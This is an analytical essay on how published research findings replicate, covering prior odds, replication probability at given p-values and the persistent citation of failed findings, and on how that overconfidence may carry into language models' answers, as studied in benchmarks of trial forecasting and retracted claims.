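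Candidate-gene researchers could reasonably answer that they did not pick their genes at random. A good biological theory raises the prior odds, and if the odds are high enough, the ordinary significance threshold is adequate. *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* puts the acceptable prior odds somewhere between even and 10 to 1 against. It adds that the poor record of candidate-gene studies suggests researchers generally exaggerated their prior odds.

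### Several teams, and the results nobody sees

The third row of the table covers a popular hypothesis. If ten teams test each variant and readers hear only that at least one got a significant result, that result is weaker evidence than if only one team had run the test, because ten tests are more likely than one to produce a significant result by chance. Ioannidis concluded that isolated findings are less reliable in fields where many teams are competing.

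A finding needs less discounting when several studies support it. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the formula to cases where at least $r$ of $n$ studies are significant. With prior odds of 1 to 10 and power of 0.2, three significant results out of ten make a hypothesis 74 percent likely to be true. At prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the same three results make it 0.3 percent likely, and it takes eight out of ten to exceed 70 percent.

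All of this assumes the reader knows how many studies there were. With strong publication bias, a reader may see only the five successes from 100 studies of a variant that has no effect. Five successes and no failures looks even better than the last row of the table, but here it is no evidence that the variant has an effect. Moonesinghe and colleagues give the same warning, which applies directly to the literature on 5-HTTLPR.

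Ioannidis also modeled bias within studies as $u$, the share of results that should have been null but are reported as findings anyway. In the example above, a $u$ of 0.1 would cut the share of true results at p below 0.05 from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. Most results in the genome-wide row would also be false, because about 10,000 variants with no effect would now pass, which plainly didn't happen in practice.

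Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected to this part of the model in a critique of the original essay. They argued that it prevents even a meta-analysis from providing more than modest evidence, so the assumptions partly build in the alarming conclusion. The algebra supports them, since even with perfect power and a threshold of zero, the probability can't rise above $R/(R+u)$, however good the data. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the original essay's estimates ran from 0.1 to 85 percent depending on the type of study, and that most non-randomized, smaller studies probably fall below 50 percent even with no bias at all. The two points are compatible. A researcher who tries several outcomes can turn a p-value of 0.2 into 0.04 fairly easily, but not into one in a billion, so $u$ ought to shrink as the threshold tightens. The "most" in the original essay's title depends on guesses about $R$ and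 $u$, which nobody has measured for science as a whole.

The prior also depends on how small an effect can be and still count as "true". The 2025 GWAS of depression estimated that about 6 percent of common variants contribute, which is 60 times the 1 in 1,000 in the example. But nearly all of those effects are far too small for an ordinary candidate-gene study to have power of 0.5. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* traces the true-or-false framework to the interpretation of diagnostic tests, where a patient either has the disease or doesn't, but effects in psychology or nutrition are usually a matter of degree.

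### How likely is the result to come out again?

The formula has one more limitation, which is that it treats every result below the threshold alike. A p-value of exactly 0.05 is much weaker evidence than the average significant result. Bayarri and colleagues give an upper bound, valid under fairly general conditions, on how much a p-value can multiply the odds in favor of an effect:

$$\frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}$$

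For p = 0.05 the bound is about 2.5, and for p = 0.01 it is about 8. A reader who takes p = 0.05 to mean odds of 20 to 1 is off by a factor of at least eight.

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, avoid both problems. They ask how likely a finding with a particular p-value is to be significant again, in the same direction, if someone repeats the study with the same sample size. Their model has three steps:

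1. Each study has a true effect $z$, measured in units of the study's own standard error (the typical size of its sampling error). Across a literature, these true effects follow some distribution.
2. The study's estimate is $z$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.
3. The result gets published with a probability that depends only on how far the estimate is from zero, or in other words on its p-value.

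A replication keeps the same $z$ and draws new noise. The average chance of success at a given p-value, which they call predictive power, is

$$r(p)=\frac{\int \left[1-\Phi(1.96-z)\right]\varphi(c_p-z)\,\tilde{\pi}(z)\,dz}{\int \varphi(c_p-z)\,\tilde{\pi}(z)\,dz}$$

Here $c_p$ is the distance from zero that gives the p-value (1.96 for p = 0.05), and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. $\tilde{\pi}$ is the distribution of true effects, made symmetric around zero because p-values don't show the direction of an effect. The formula averages the chance that a replication succeeds if the true effect is $z$ (the square bracket), weighting each $z$ by how common such effects are times how likely they are to produce that p-value.

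Suppose 80 percent of the studies in a literature test a weak effect ($z$ = 0.5) and 20 percent test a strong one ($z$ = 2.8, which gives power of 0.8). Studies of weak effects rarely reach p = 0.05, but they are so common that they supply 69 percent of the results with exactly that p-value. The weak-effect results replicate about 6 percent of the time and the strong-effect results 80 percent of the time, so the average replication rate for findings at p = 0.05 is 29 percent.

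Vu and Faridani used the original papers in three large replication projects to estimate the distribution of true effects, correcting for publication bias. The table also includes a similar estimate for medicine from van Zwet and Goodman's *How large should the next study be?* (2022), which used more than 40,000 trials from the Cochrane Collaboration's database of systematic reviews.

| Chance of a significant same-sized replication | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.005 |
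|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Psychology | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Social science experiments in *Science* and *Nature* | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Medical trials | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

At p = 0.05, these chances of replication are well below the 50 percent we would expect if the original estimates were exactly correct, because many of those estimates were too large. A finding in any of the first three groups needs a p-value of around 0.0001 or less to have an 80 percent chance of replicating.

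Adjusted for the replication projects' larger samples, the forecasts were well calibrated overall and slightly more accurate than prediction markets, in which researchers bet on the outcomes. For psychology alone, the Brier score was 0.243, barely better than always forecasting a 50% chance. So a p-value and a field's distribution of effects give a decent estimate of the average replication rate but don't predict very well which individual psychology studies will replicate. The economics estimates rest on 18 studies and the social science ones on 21, so the difference between 0.10 and 0.25 may not mean much.

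### Does publication bias change the discount?

The formula for $r(p)$ doesn't include publication bias because we assume that journals select results only by p-value. Suppose journals reject nine out of ten results with p above 0.05. The published literature will then contain far too many significant results, but the mix of weak and strong effects among studies with p = 0.05 won't change. In the made-up literature, 69 percent of those results still come from weak effects, and 29 percent still replicate. *Assessment of P-value variability in the current replicability crisis* (2016) relies on the same principle for intervals that predict a replication's result, which should be unaffected by selection if they use the actual distribution of effects.

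A reader who knows a finding's p-value and the distribution of true effects shouldn't discount the finding again for publication bias. The bias still distorts meta-analyses and hides the failures that a reader would need to count. The result also assumes that journals select findings only by p-value. If editors prefer a startling claim to a dull one at the same p-value, and startling claims are more often wrong, published findings will replicate less often than the formula predicts.

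P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Small adjustments barely affect the chance that a finding replicates. In Vu and Faridani's example, a researcher nudges a p-value from 0.06 down to 0.049, and the chance of replication is nearly the same at both values. But this reasoning doesn't cover larger adjustments, which are common. *I Just Ran a Thousand Analyses* notes, for instance, that researchers on gene-environment interactions can often redefine the gene, the environment or the outcome.

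The replication rate changes if each team in the made-up literature tests up to five independent outcomes and reports the first with p below 0.05. Teams studying a strong effect usually succeed on the first test, while teams studying a weak one use most of their tests and so contribute many more just-significant results than before. Weak effects now supply 88 percent of the results at p = 0.05, and the chance of replication falls from 29 to about 15 percent. The discount at a given p-value therefore changes when researchers select outcomes this way, although it stays the same when journals select results.

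Vu and Faridani doubt that p-hacking explains much of the low replicability, because their model predicts replication outcomes well without it. They also applied a more flexible version of the method to published economics papers. At p = 0.05, it gave a replication probability of 0.34 for randomized trials and 0.43 to 0.50 for studies that look for natural experiments in existing data, even though some of those studies show more signs of p-hacking. They attribute the higher probabilities to larger samples. The model's predictive success is fairly strong evidence for the laboratory experiments that people have replicated. The economics comparison is weaker evidence, because nobody has replicated those papers on the same scale and the estimates come from a model that assumes no p-hacking.

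### Shrinking the effect

Even if a finding is real, the published estimate is usually too big. There is a simple rule for the case where true effects in a literature follow a normal curve centered on zero. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects, in units of the study's standard error, the best guess at the true effect is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{1+\tau^2}\times\text{the published estimate}$$

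When true effects vary about as much as the sampling error, $\tau$ is 1 and the reader should keep half of the estimate. A study four times as large has half the standard error, so $\tau$ is 2 and the reader should keep 80 percent. This is why a large GWAS needs little shrinking compared with a study of 50 students.

The average effect in the 2015 psychology replications was also half its original size, and in the SCORE replications it was about 40 percent. Selection and noise may not account for all of the decline. *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment* (2019) adjusted for selection in 46 pairs of original and replication studies and still estimated that 10 of the effects had declined by at least a quarter. P-hacking or differences in materials or participants could cause such declines. People who plan replications often allow for a smaller effect. According to *The assessment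 of replicability using the sum of p-values*, some projects cut the original estimate by 25 or even 50 percent when deciding how many people to recruit.

### What a failed replication is worth

Vu and Faridani call an effect "near null" if a replication of the same size would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding it. For economics experiments, they estimate a 16 percent chance that a result with p = 0.05 is near null. A successful replication cuts that to 2 percent, but a failed one raises it only to 21 percent.

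Near-null effects replicate about 3 percent of the time and the average finding 25 percent of the time, so a successful replication multiplies the probability that an effect is near null by 0.03/0.25, or 0.12. A failure multiplies it by 0.97/0.75, or only about 1.3, because failures are common whether or not the effect is near null. A failure would be more informative in a much larger replication. If the replication could detect 90 percent of the effects that aren't near null, a failure would raise the same finding's probability of being near null from 0.16 to about 0.65.

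In the social science experiments, the probability starts at 0.76, then falls to 0.21 after a successful replication or rises to 0.82 after a failed one. Most of the doubt after a failed replication was therefore already justified before the attempt.

A real effect can count as near null, because the definition depends on the size of the original study. The strongest variant in the earlier depression GWAS has a real effect, with an odds ratio of 1.044, but it would count as near null in a candidate-gene study of the median size (345 people), even under favorable assumptions.

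### Discounting too much

Disbelieving everything in a weak literature would be a mistake. In van Zwet and Goodman's medical trials, a result with p = 0.05 has only a 29 percent chance of reaching significance again, but the direction of the effect is right 93 percent of the time. At p = 0.005 the figures are 50 and 99 percent. A model that gives 0.29 and a model that gives 0.93 could therefore both be well calibrated about the same trial, if the first was asked whether the result would replicate and the second whether the treatment helps. Any test of a model's confidence has to specify which question is being asked. The 93 percent also comes from a database of mostly randomized trials and wouldn't carry over to a cohort study of diet, where confounding can make the direction wrong however small the p-value is.

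The Brier score shows what excessive doubt costs. If a share $h$ of claims hold up and a model assigns all of them the probability $q$, its expected score is

$$h(1-h)+(q-h)^2$$

A model that gives every claim the same number cannot avoid the first part. The second part is the penalty for choosing the wrong number. The next table uses success rates of 1 percent from the genetics illustration, 36 percent from the 2015 psychology project, and 86 percent from the cognitive and behavioral studies that Dumas-Mallet and colleagues checked against later meta-analyses.

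| Probability given to every claim | 1% hold up | 36% hold up | 86% hold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (believes nearly everything) | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 (dismisses nearly everything) | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

Dismissing published findings works very well for the candidate genes. In psychology, it works better than believing them but worse than staying undecided, and it works very badly for the comparisons in the last column. A model that had learned only that "psychology doesn't replicate" would make the mistake of dismissing those comparisons, since many of them come from psychology studies.

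A study's methods are a better guide than its field to how much its findings should be discounted. The SCORE results suggested that a field is usually too broad a unit, and psychiatric genetics, for example, includes both candidate-gene studies and GWAS. Ioannidis estimated that a finding from a large, well-run randomized trial with even prior odds is true about 85 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for a well-powered exploratory epidemiological study with prior odds of 1 to 10. Both figures include guesses about bias, so their order is more reliable than their exact values.

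For a single claim, the p-value, the sample size and any later tests should count for more than either label. Vu and Faridani estimate that a psychology finding with p = 0.00005 has an 80 percent chance of replicating, compared with 22 percent for one with p = 0.05. Across their seven groups of studies, replicability at p = 0.05 rose steadily with the typical sample size, which suggests that much of the apparent difference between fields is due to sample size.

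These discounts overlap. The 22 percent already reflects psychology's small effects and small samples. A reader who halves it because the study is from psychology, and halves it again because the sample was small, counts the same weakness three times and ends up at about 5 percent.

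## How could a field's confidence reach a model's answers?

A careful reader can check a finding's p-value and sample size to decide whether to discount it. In a language model's pretraining data, the finding often appears as a single sentence in later papers, reviews, textbooks and news stories, without either number. Ego depletion, the self-control effect mentioned earlier, is a convenient example to trace from the journals to a model's answer. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) examined how researchers cited ego depletion before and after a large replication failed to find the effect.

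### What later papers repeat

The classic ego-depletion experiment appeared in 1998, with 67 participants and an effect of 2.05 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested the idea on 2,141 people with a computer-based task and found an effect of 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Annual citations to the 1998 experiment barely changed, from 191 in 2015 to 199 in 2019. In a random sample of the citing papers, Hardwicke and colleagues classed 79 percent as favorable before the replication and 77 percent after it. Of the papers that cited the experiment, only 20 percent in 2017 and 18 percent in 2019 also cited the replication.

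Citation counts give a rough idea of what is in a model's training text. By the end of 2019, 1,974 papers had cited the 1998 experiment. If 200 of them appeared in each of the three years after the replication, and a fifth of those also cited the replication, then about 120 papers, or 6 percent of the total, cited both. Other papers cite the replication without the 1998 experiment. So the correction is in the training text, but often in different documents from the claim, and the model has to connect them.

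Of 24 sampled papers that cited both the original study and the replication but still favored the original, 13 explicitly defended it. In this case and the other cases examined, defenders mostly argued that the replication used different methods or that the effect occurs only under particular conditions. They may be right, but readers of a paper that omits the replication won't learn from it that the effect is disputed.

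Ego depletion might be an unusually persistent case, but *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined a broader sample of 80 papers from three replication projects in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations by the end of 2019 than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the replication results came out, and only 12 percent of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

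A blog post with the same title, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), collects some criticism. Carol Ting and the statistician Andrew Gelman object to calling a paper "nonreplicable" after one replication attempt misses a p-value threshold, since some of those findings may be true. Gelman also noticed that UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, reported that papers that replicate are "cited 153 times less", but 153 is a difference in the number of citations, not a ratio. The journal article uses almost the same phrase. A person or model that learns the result from either sentence could greatly overestimate the effect.

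It is also more certain that a failed replication has little effect on a paper's citations than that failed papers attract more of them. Arslan and Eleftheriadou (2019), in *Revised*, checked 99 studies from the 2015 psychology project and found that replication status did not predict citations before or after the results came out. Even researchers whose own studies had failed, and who presumably knew it, kept citing them about as often as researchers whose studies had replicated cited theirs. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* analyzed 98 articles from the same project and estimated that failure reduced citations by 5 to 9 percent relative to success, a difference not significantly different from zero. Fewer than 3 percent of the citing articles also cited the replication attempt.

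*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) gives the most encouraging estimate. Across 228 papers that failed to replicate, a published failure was associated with a 14 percent drop in citations on average, and the drop grew over time. That decline helps, but it leaves 86 percent of the expected later citations, along with everything written before the failure. Nutrition may have the same problem. Hardwicke and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers kept citing observational studies in epidemiology favorably after randomized trials had strongly contradicted them.

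### Famous failures and obscure ones

Citation counts leave out much of a model's training text, and people write a lot about famous failures. News stories, blog essays and methods courses have all retold the story of 5-HTTLPR as a warning, so a model trained on them might learn the correction better than the claim. Researchers sometimes respond to failed replications too. *Is Ego-Depletion Resistant to Replication Failures?* (Schimmack, 2022) reports that publications and citations on the serotonin gene declined once it was clear that key findings did not replicate, whereas those on ego depletion kept rising.

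Little of this secondary text exists for an obscure failed replication. The 2015 project reported its 100 replications in one paper, and most of the attention went to the overall rate. As Arslan and Eleftheriadou point out, researchers may have missed the result for a particular study. The citation data fit this explanation. Ego depletion and facial feedback (the idea that making people smile makes things seem funnier) each had a replication report of their own. About a fifth of the papers citing the ego-depletion experiment mentioned its replication, and for facial feedback the share rose from 13 to 41 percent within a few years. For the 98 ordinary articles, the share was under 3 percent, although that figure includes successful replications, which researchers may feel less need to mention.

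The 23 laboratories took their computer task from a small 2014 ego-depletion experiment that doesn't fit the pattern. It had only 36 citations by the end of 2019, but more than 88 percent of the papers that cited it after the replication also cited the replication. A claim's effect on a model should depend on how often text about the claim also mentions the failed replication.

Among claims that failed to replicate, models should therefore be more overconfident about those whose failure got little discussion. When a model has no information about a particular claim, it has to rely on its estimate of how often such claims hold up. Suppose that estimate is 0.9 for psychology findings, but only 36 percent of them hold up. The model could give ego depletion a probability of 0.1, because its training data included discussion of the replication, and still be overconfident by 0.54 on average about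 findings it has no information about. If its estimate were 0.36, it would not be overconfident on average, though it still couldn't identify which obscure findings were wrong.

A test of the prediction therefore needs obscure claims that replicated as well as ones that failed to. If the test included only failed claims, a model that rated every claim as doubtful would appear to have learned the replication record.

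There is little direct evidence from models. In Thelwall's test, three open-weight models missed most of 161 high-profile retractions, which shows that publicity does not guarantee that a model learns a correction. The test did not compare famous papers with obscure ones, so it can't show how much difference fame makes.

### From training text to an answer

Post-training can add confidence that doesn't come from the literature. If human raters or an automatic scorer compare two answers about self-control without information on how well the research has replicated, they may well rate the firmer, tidier answer higher, and the model then learns to sound sure.

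Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, show how much post-training can change a model's probabilities. They described everyday, business and health scenarios to 16 models and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure, which should add up to 100. Their score for each scenario is

$$\text{Skew}=s^{+}-(100-s^{-})$$

where $s^{+}$ is the stated chance of success and $s^{-}$ the stated chance of failure. A model that answers 70 and 40 scores +10. Fourteen of the models had positive average scores, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had negative ones.

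A positive score on Cho and Koshiyama's formula, which they call optimism, means that the model gives too much probability to whichever outcome it is asked about. The formula rearranges to $s^{+}+s^{-}-100$, which stays the same if success and failure swap places, so it can't show optimism by itself. Their separate measures for the two kinds of question can distinguish this tendency from true optimism. Either tendency could produce overclaiming, because people usually ask whether a gene raises the risk of depression, not whether it has no effect.

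The study compared 11 models before and after post-training, so architecture and pretraining were the same within each pair. Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. Two of the Llama models gave usable answers only about 60 percent of the time before post-training, so their exact shifts are uncertain. When a scenario stated the relevant base rate, the models reported it and the skew disappeared. None of the scenarios concerned a scientific claim, but if post-training can move probabilities this far, two chat models could learn from the same papers and still differ considerably in confidence. A study of inherited overclaiming should therefore test models both before and after post-training.

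Many systems also search for documents before they answer. Chauhan argues that a query built around a hypothesis is more similar to abstracts that support it than to reports of null results, which may describe the effect in other words. Authors also tend to leave negative findings out of the titles and abstracts that search tools rely on. A search for ways to restore depleted self-control will probably return papers that assume self-control can be depleted, while a search for whether ego depletion replicates should find the 2016 study. The results of both searches are relevant, but only the second set shows that the effect is disputed. Chauhan doesn't measure how often this happens.

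Some evidence suggests that the choice of documents given to a model affects its answers. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast the results of clinical trials. In early experiments, giving the models preclinical evidence, such as animal and observational studies, consistently made the forecasts worse, while results from similar completed trials helped somewhat. An overly positive preclinical literature could explain the worse forecasts, but irrelevant material could also have distracted the models.

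In some AI research systems, one model also reviews another's output. In Chauhan's example, a system that has retrieved only favorable papers proposes research on ego depletion, and an automated reviewer rewards the proposal for its novelty, social relevance and well-supported citations.

The evidence about model reviewers is indirect. Chauhan cites findings that model judges favor longer answers and answers shown first, but these don't show that they favor positive results over null ones. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, suggests that a reviewer trained mostly on successful studies may not recognize a failing one, and says that nobody has tested this. Such a weakness could already affect peer review, since Pangram Labs, a detection company, flagged 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated.

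### Can these effects be multiplied?

Chauhan tries to quantify how the stages combine, starting from psychology's null result gap of 0.56. This is the 92 percent of findings that Chauhan assumes the literature presents as successes, minus the 36 percent that replicated in the 2015 project. Using the 97 percent of original studies that reported significant results would raise the gap to 0.61. The definition of success matters much more, since the gap shrinks to 0.15 under the looser criterion that 77 percent of the replications met. Chauhan also gives rough gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery, where one team reproduced 11 of 53 landmark studies, and 0.35 for cancer biology.

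The next step is an "amplification index", which multiplies one factor each for retrieval, generation and evaluation:

$$A_\Delta=\alpha_1\,\alpha_2\,\alpha_3=1.4\times1.3\times1.2\approx2.18$$

Chauhan chose these multipliers without measuring them in any system and calls them first-order estimates. The retrieval factor of 1.4 is a rounded figure inspired by a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to reach publication. The generation factor draws on research on exaggeration in AI summaries. With smaller factors of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1, the index is 1.52.

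The paper also computes the index in two ways. The definition above leaves out the null result gap and gives 2.18 for the imagined pipeline. A later calculation for the same pipeline uses the same symbol but includes the gap, giving 0.56 × 2.18 ≈ 1.22. A reader comparing index values needs to know which version produced them.

A bigger difficulty is that psychology's gap has almost no room to grow. If 36 percent of hypotheses hold up, the gap can't exceed 0.64, even if a system presents every hypothesis as a success. A rise from 0.56 to 0.64 would be 14 percent, far less than the "2.18×" amplification of corpus distortion in the paper's abstract. Chauhan acknowledges that the index's value of 1.22 isn't a probability and describes it as a sign of saturation, but then the index no longer measures how wrong a system's answers would be.

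The formula also assumes the answer to the main question, because it requires every multiplier to be at least 1. A search tool that reliably found failed replications would need a multiplier below 1. Chauhan's qualitative argument, that small biases add up when they all point the same way, is sound, but researchers would have to measure whether they do in real systems.

### When AI-written papers become training text

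AI-written papers create a feedback loop if they enter the literature and later models train on them. Chauhan describes two ways this could create false support. Several systems might draw on the same one-sided literature, reach the same wrong conclusion and cite one another as independent evidence. Or one system might cite another's untested claim, making the claim appear confirmed.

Both would remove the usual reason for trusting a finding that several studies support. In the earlier genetics illustration, a variant was 1 percent likely to be real after one significant study and 8 percent likely after at least three significant results in ten independent studies. If three papers all rest on the same single study, the probability stays at 1 percent, but someone counting papers would not notice.

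So far there is more evidence for the conditions behind this loop than for the loop itself. Chauhan cites a report in which GPTZero, another detection company, found 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, so machine errors are getting past reviewers. According to Lee, submissions to ICLR rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026, which leaves less time to check each one. Chauhan also draws an analogy with model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer parts of the original data. Science could lose null results and caveats in the same way. But nobody has shown that the null result gap is growing for this reason, and AI systems could also narrow it by running cheap replications, if someone publishes the failures.

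### Testing inheritance with clinical trials

Lee proposes to test inheritance directly. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, and show several models only what was known at the start, such as the drug, the disease and the design. Each model would estimate each trial's chance of success. Lee expects models to give "systematically higher success probabilities" to trials that went on to fail. A second experiment would add records of related successes, failures or both to the prompt, with or without an analysis of why the failures happened. Lee predicts that adding successes alone will make the forecasts worse.

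Trials are a good choice because the registry lists many whose results never reached a journal, but the proposed measures need work. Lee's main measure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful trial above a randomly chosen failed one. This measures discrimination, so a model could score perfectly while being far too optimistic. Looking only at failed trials doesn't solve this, because a calibrated forecaster also gives them some chance of success. Excess confidence, calculated over all the trials, would measure overestimation directly.

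A model may also recall a trial's result instead of forecasting it. *DeepImagine* (2026), a paper on forecasting trial outcomes, warns that older sets of trials include many whose outcomes probably appear in pretraining text. Lee's completed trials could have the same problem.

Lee also suggests comparing medical subfields to see whether models make larger errors where publication bias is greater. Lee would take a positive correlation as evidence that publication bias directly causes the errors. But the measures of bias and error both depend on the actual success rate, so this comparison has the same flaw as comparing fields by their replication rates.

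The closest completed test predates the proposal. In *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked older models whether trials would succeed, and the models almost always predicted success. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted fewer than 1 percent of the failures among over 2,000 trials, and Llama 3 correctly predicted 9 percent among about 600. The tests of GPT-4 and GPT-4o used only about 40 trials each. GPT-4 correctly predicted 6 percent of the failures, and GPT-4o either 15 or 21 percent, because the paper's table and text give different figures.

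This could be the inherited optimism that Lee predicts, but yes-or-no predictions can't show whether the models were overconfident. A forecaster who thought that each trial had a 55 percent chance of success would also say yes every time, without being overconfident. HINT, a specialized model in the same study, predicted failure more often than the language models did, but its balanced accuracy was about the same. It recognized 47 percent of failures but only 58 percent of successes, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 52.5 percent.

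Wang and colleagues addressed the memory problem by using trials whose results became public only after a cutoff date. On their Summer 2025 set, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both reached a balanced accuracy of about 74 percent when predicting whether a treatment would significantly outperform its comparator. A model that always predicted success would get 50 percent. Even if these models identified every success, they must have correctly predicted at least 47 percent of the failures, so they weren't just predicting success like the 2024 models. When predicting whether a trial would meet a stated endpoint, their balanced accuracy was only about 58 percent, compared with 68 percent for a small neural network. The lower score is compatible with a strong bias toward predicting success, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the models' errors were wrong predictions of success.

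*SciPredict* (2026) extends forecasting to experiments in the natural sciences and asks forecasters to rate how predictable each outcome is. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5 to 80 percent as their ratings rose. The models' ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy, but this could happen whether the models expected too many successes or too few.

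## Do models affirm findings that were refuted, retracted or unsupported?

Models ought to find it easier to judge findings that journals have already published, and in some cases withdrawn, than to forecast a clinical trial whose result they should not have seen. Several teams have tested models on such findings closed-book, meaning that the model answers from what it learned in training, without searching the web.

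### What 80 percent accuracy is worth

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles published since 2021 in nine marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT ten times whether each hypothesis was true or false, and marked an answer correct if it matched what the article found. GPT-3.5 was right 76.5 percent of the time in mid-2024, and GPT-5 mini was right 80 percent of the time in mid-2025. On hypotheses the articles did not support, accuracy was only 13.6 percent in 2024 and 16.4 percent in 2025.

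GPT-5 mini therefore answered "true" to unsupported hypotheses about 84 percent of the time. This raises the question of how well a program would do if it answered "true" to everything. Its score would equal the share of hypotheses that the articles supported. The paper doesn't give that share, but its other figures limit what it can be. If $s$ is the share supported and $a$ is GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the supported hypotheses, then

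$$0.80 = s\,a + 0.164\,(1-s)$$

Because $a$ can't exceed 1, $s$ must be at least 0.76. The table shows what larger values of $s$ would imply.

| Share supported (the score for always answering "true") | GPT-5 mini says "true" to supported hypotheses | GPT-5 mini says "true" to unsupported hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 100% | 84% |
| 80% | 96% | 84% |
| 85% | 91% | 84% |
| 90% | 87% | 84% |

Always answering "true" would have done about as well as GPT-3.5 or better. It would also have matched or beaten GPT-5 mini if the articles supported 80 percent or more of their hypotheses, which is quite plausible for published papers. Even in the top row, which is the most favorable to the model, its balanced accuracy is 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

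Cicek and colleagues report a "chance-adjusted" accuracy of 60 percent, which they grade as barely a D, and Washington State University put the grade in the headline of its press release, *AI gets a D*. The adjustment assumes that chance would give 50 percent, but a model that nearly always answers "true" will agree with a mostly positive answer key far more often than that. Cicek and colleagues attribute the 60 percent to Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement for luck, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the reported figures, a kappa that accounts for how often "true" appears in the model's answers and in the articles' answer key can be no higher than about 0.23.

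So the model was poor at distinguishing supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. But true-or-false answers, like the yes-or-no trial forecasts, can't show whether it was overconfident.

Cicek and colleagues also take their answer key from the published literature, and they acknowledge that they can't verify that every supported hypothesis is true or every unsupported one false. A model would score 100 percent by believing every published result, and would lose a point for rightly doubting a false positive. A study of inherited overclaiming would need nearly the opposite scoring.

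The unsupported hypotheses are still informative, because the model affirmed some that the papers reported as unsupported. GPT-3.5's training text ended in about 2021, so it can't have included most of the articles. GPT-5 mini's training text could have included many of them, yet its accuracy on unsupported hypotheses was less than three points higher. One possible reason, which nobody seems to have tested, is that a paper argues for each hypothesis at some length before reporting whether it held, so a model that retains the argument but not the result would tend to affirm the hypothesis.

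Cicek and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT struggles with conditional reasoning because it did worst on moderation hypotheses, in which an effect depends on some other condition. It averaged 7.4 correct answers out of ten on these, compared with 8.2 on simple effects and 9.3 on mediation hypotheses, in which one thing affects another by way of a third. But a program that always answered "true" would also do worst on moderation hypotheses if the articles supported them less often, which is plausible because such effects usually take larger samples to detect.

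They also stress that the model's answers changed between identical prompts. In 2025 it was right all ten times for 73 percent of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times for about half of the rest. Asking again, as the paper recommends, would not have exposed the errors it made all ten times.

### Retracted papers and their claims

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) collected 217 articles that had drawn a lot of attention online. About two thirds had an ordinary retraction notice, and most of the rest had a correction, a replacement version or a published expression of concern. The team gave GPT-4o-mini each title and abstract and asked it 30 times to grade the article's quality from one star to four, using the standards of Britain's national research assessment.

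None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. Nearly three quarters of the articles averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). The model called 13 of the 27 articles with the lowest averages weak and described the topics of five as controversial, but its other criticisms were unrelated to why the journals had acted.

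The team had accidentally included two more articles whose "abstracts" were retraction notices. These averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, so GPT-4o-mini evidently scored retracted papers low when the notice was in the prompt.

In a second test, the team extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked GPT-4o-mini ten times whether each was true. One was that green coffee extract reduces obesity. Thelwall and an outside coder separately sorted the answers into categories, with only moderate agreement, and Thelwall then settled the differences:

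| Answer about the claim | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True or probably true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly or sometimes true | 13.0% |
| Controversial or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established or not supported | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

The paper counts the answers in the first three rows, two thirds of the total, as positive. Without "partly or sometimes true", which may be a fair answer to some of the claims, the share is 53 percent. At least one of the affirmed claims was certainly false. It named an extinct species as the earliest known cheetah, but the only fossil of that species was a forgery, and the paper that made the claim was retracted in 2012.

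The model expressed doubt about five claims all ten times. Three of these were about COVID-19 and either ivermectin, face masks or vaccination. The model's training data may have included a lot of criticism of those claims, or OpenAI may have trained it to be careful about them. The answers don't show which.

The main thing missing from this test is a comparison group of similar claims from unretracted papers. If GPT-4o-mini gives positive answers to 90 percent of those claims, then 66 percent for claims from retracted papers is a sizable discount, though still too small. If it gives positive answers to 66 percent of both, it isn't discounting the retracted ones at all.

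### How retraction differs from failed replication

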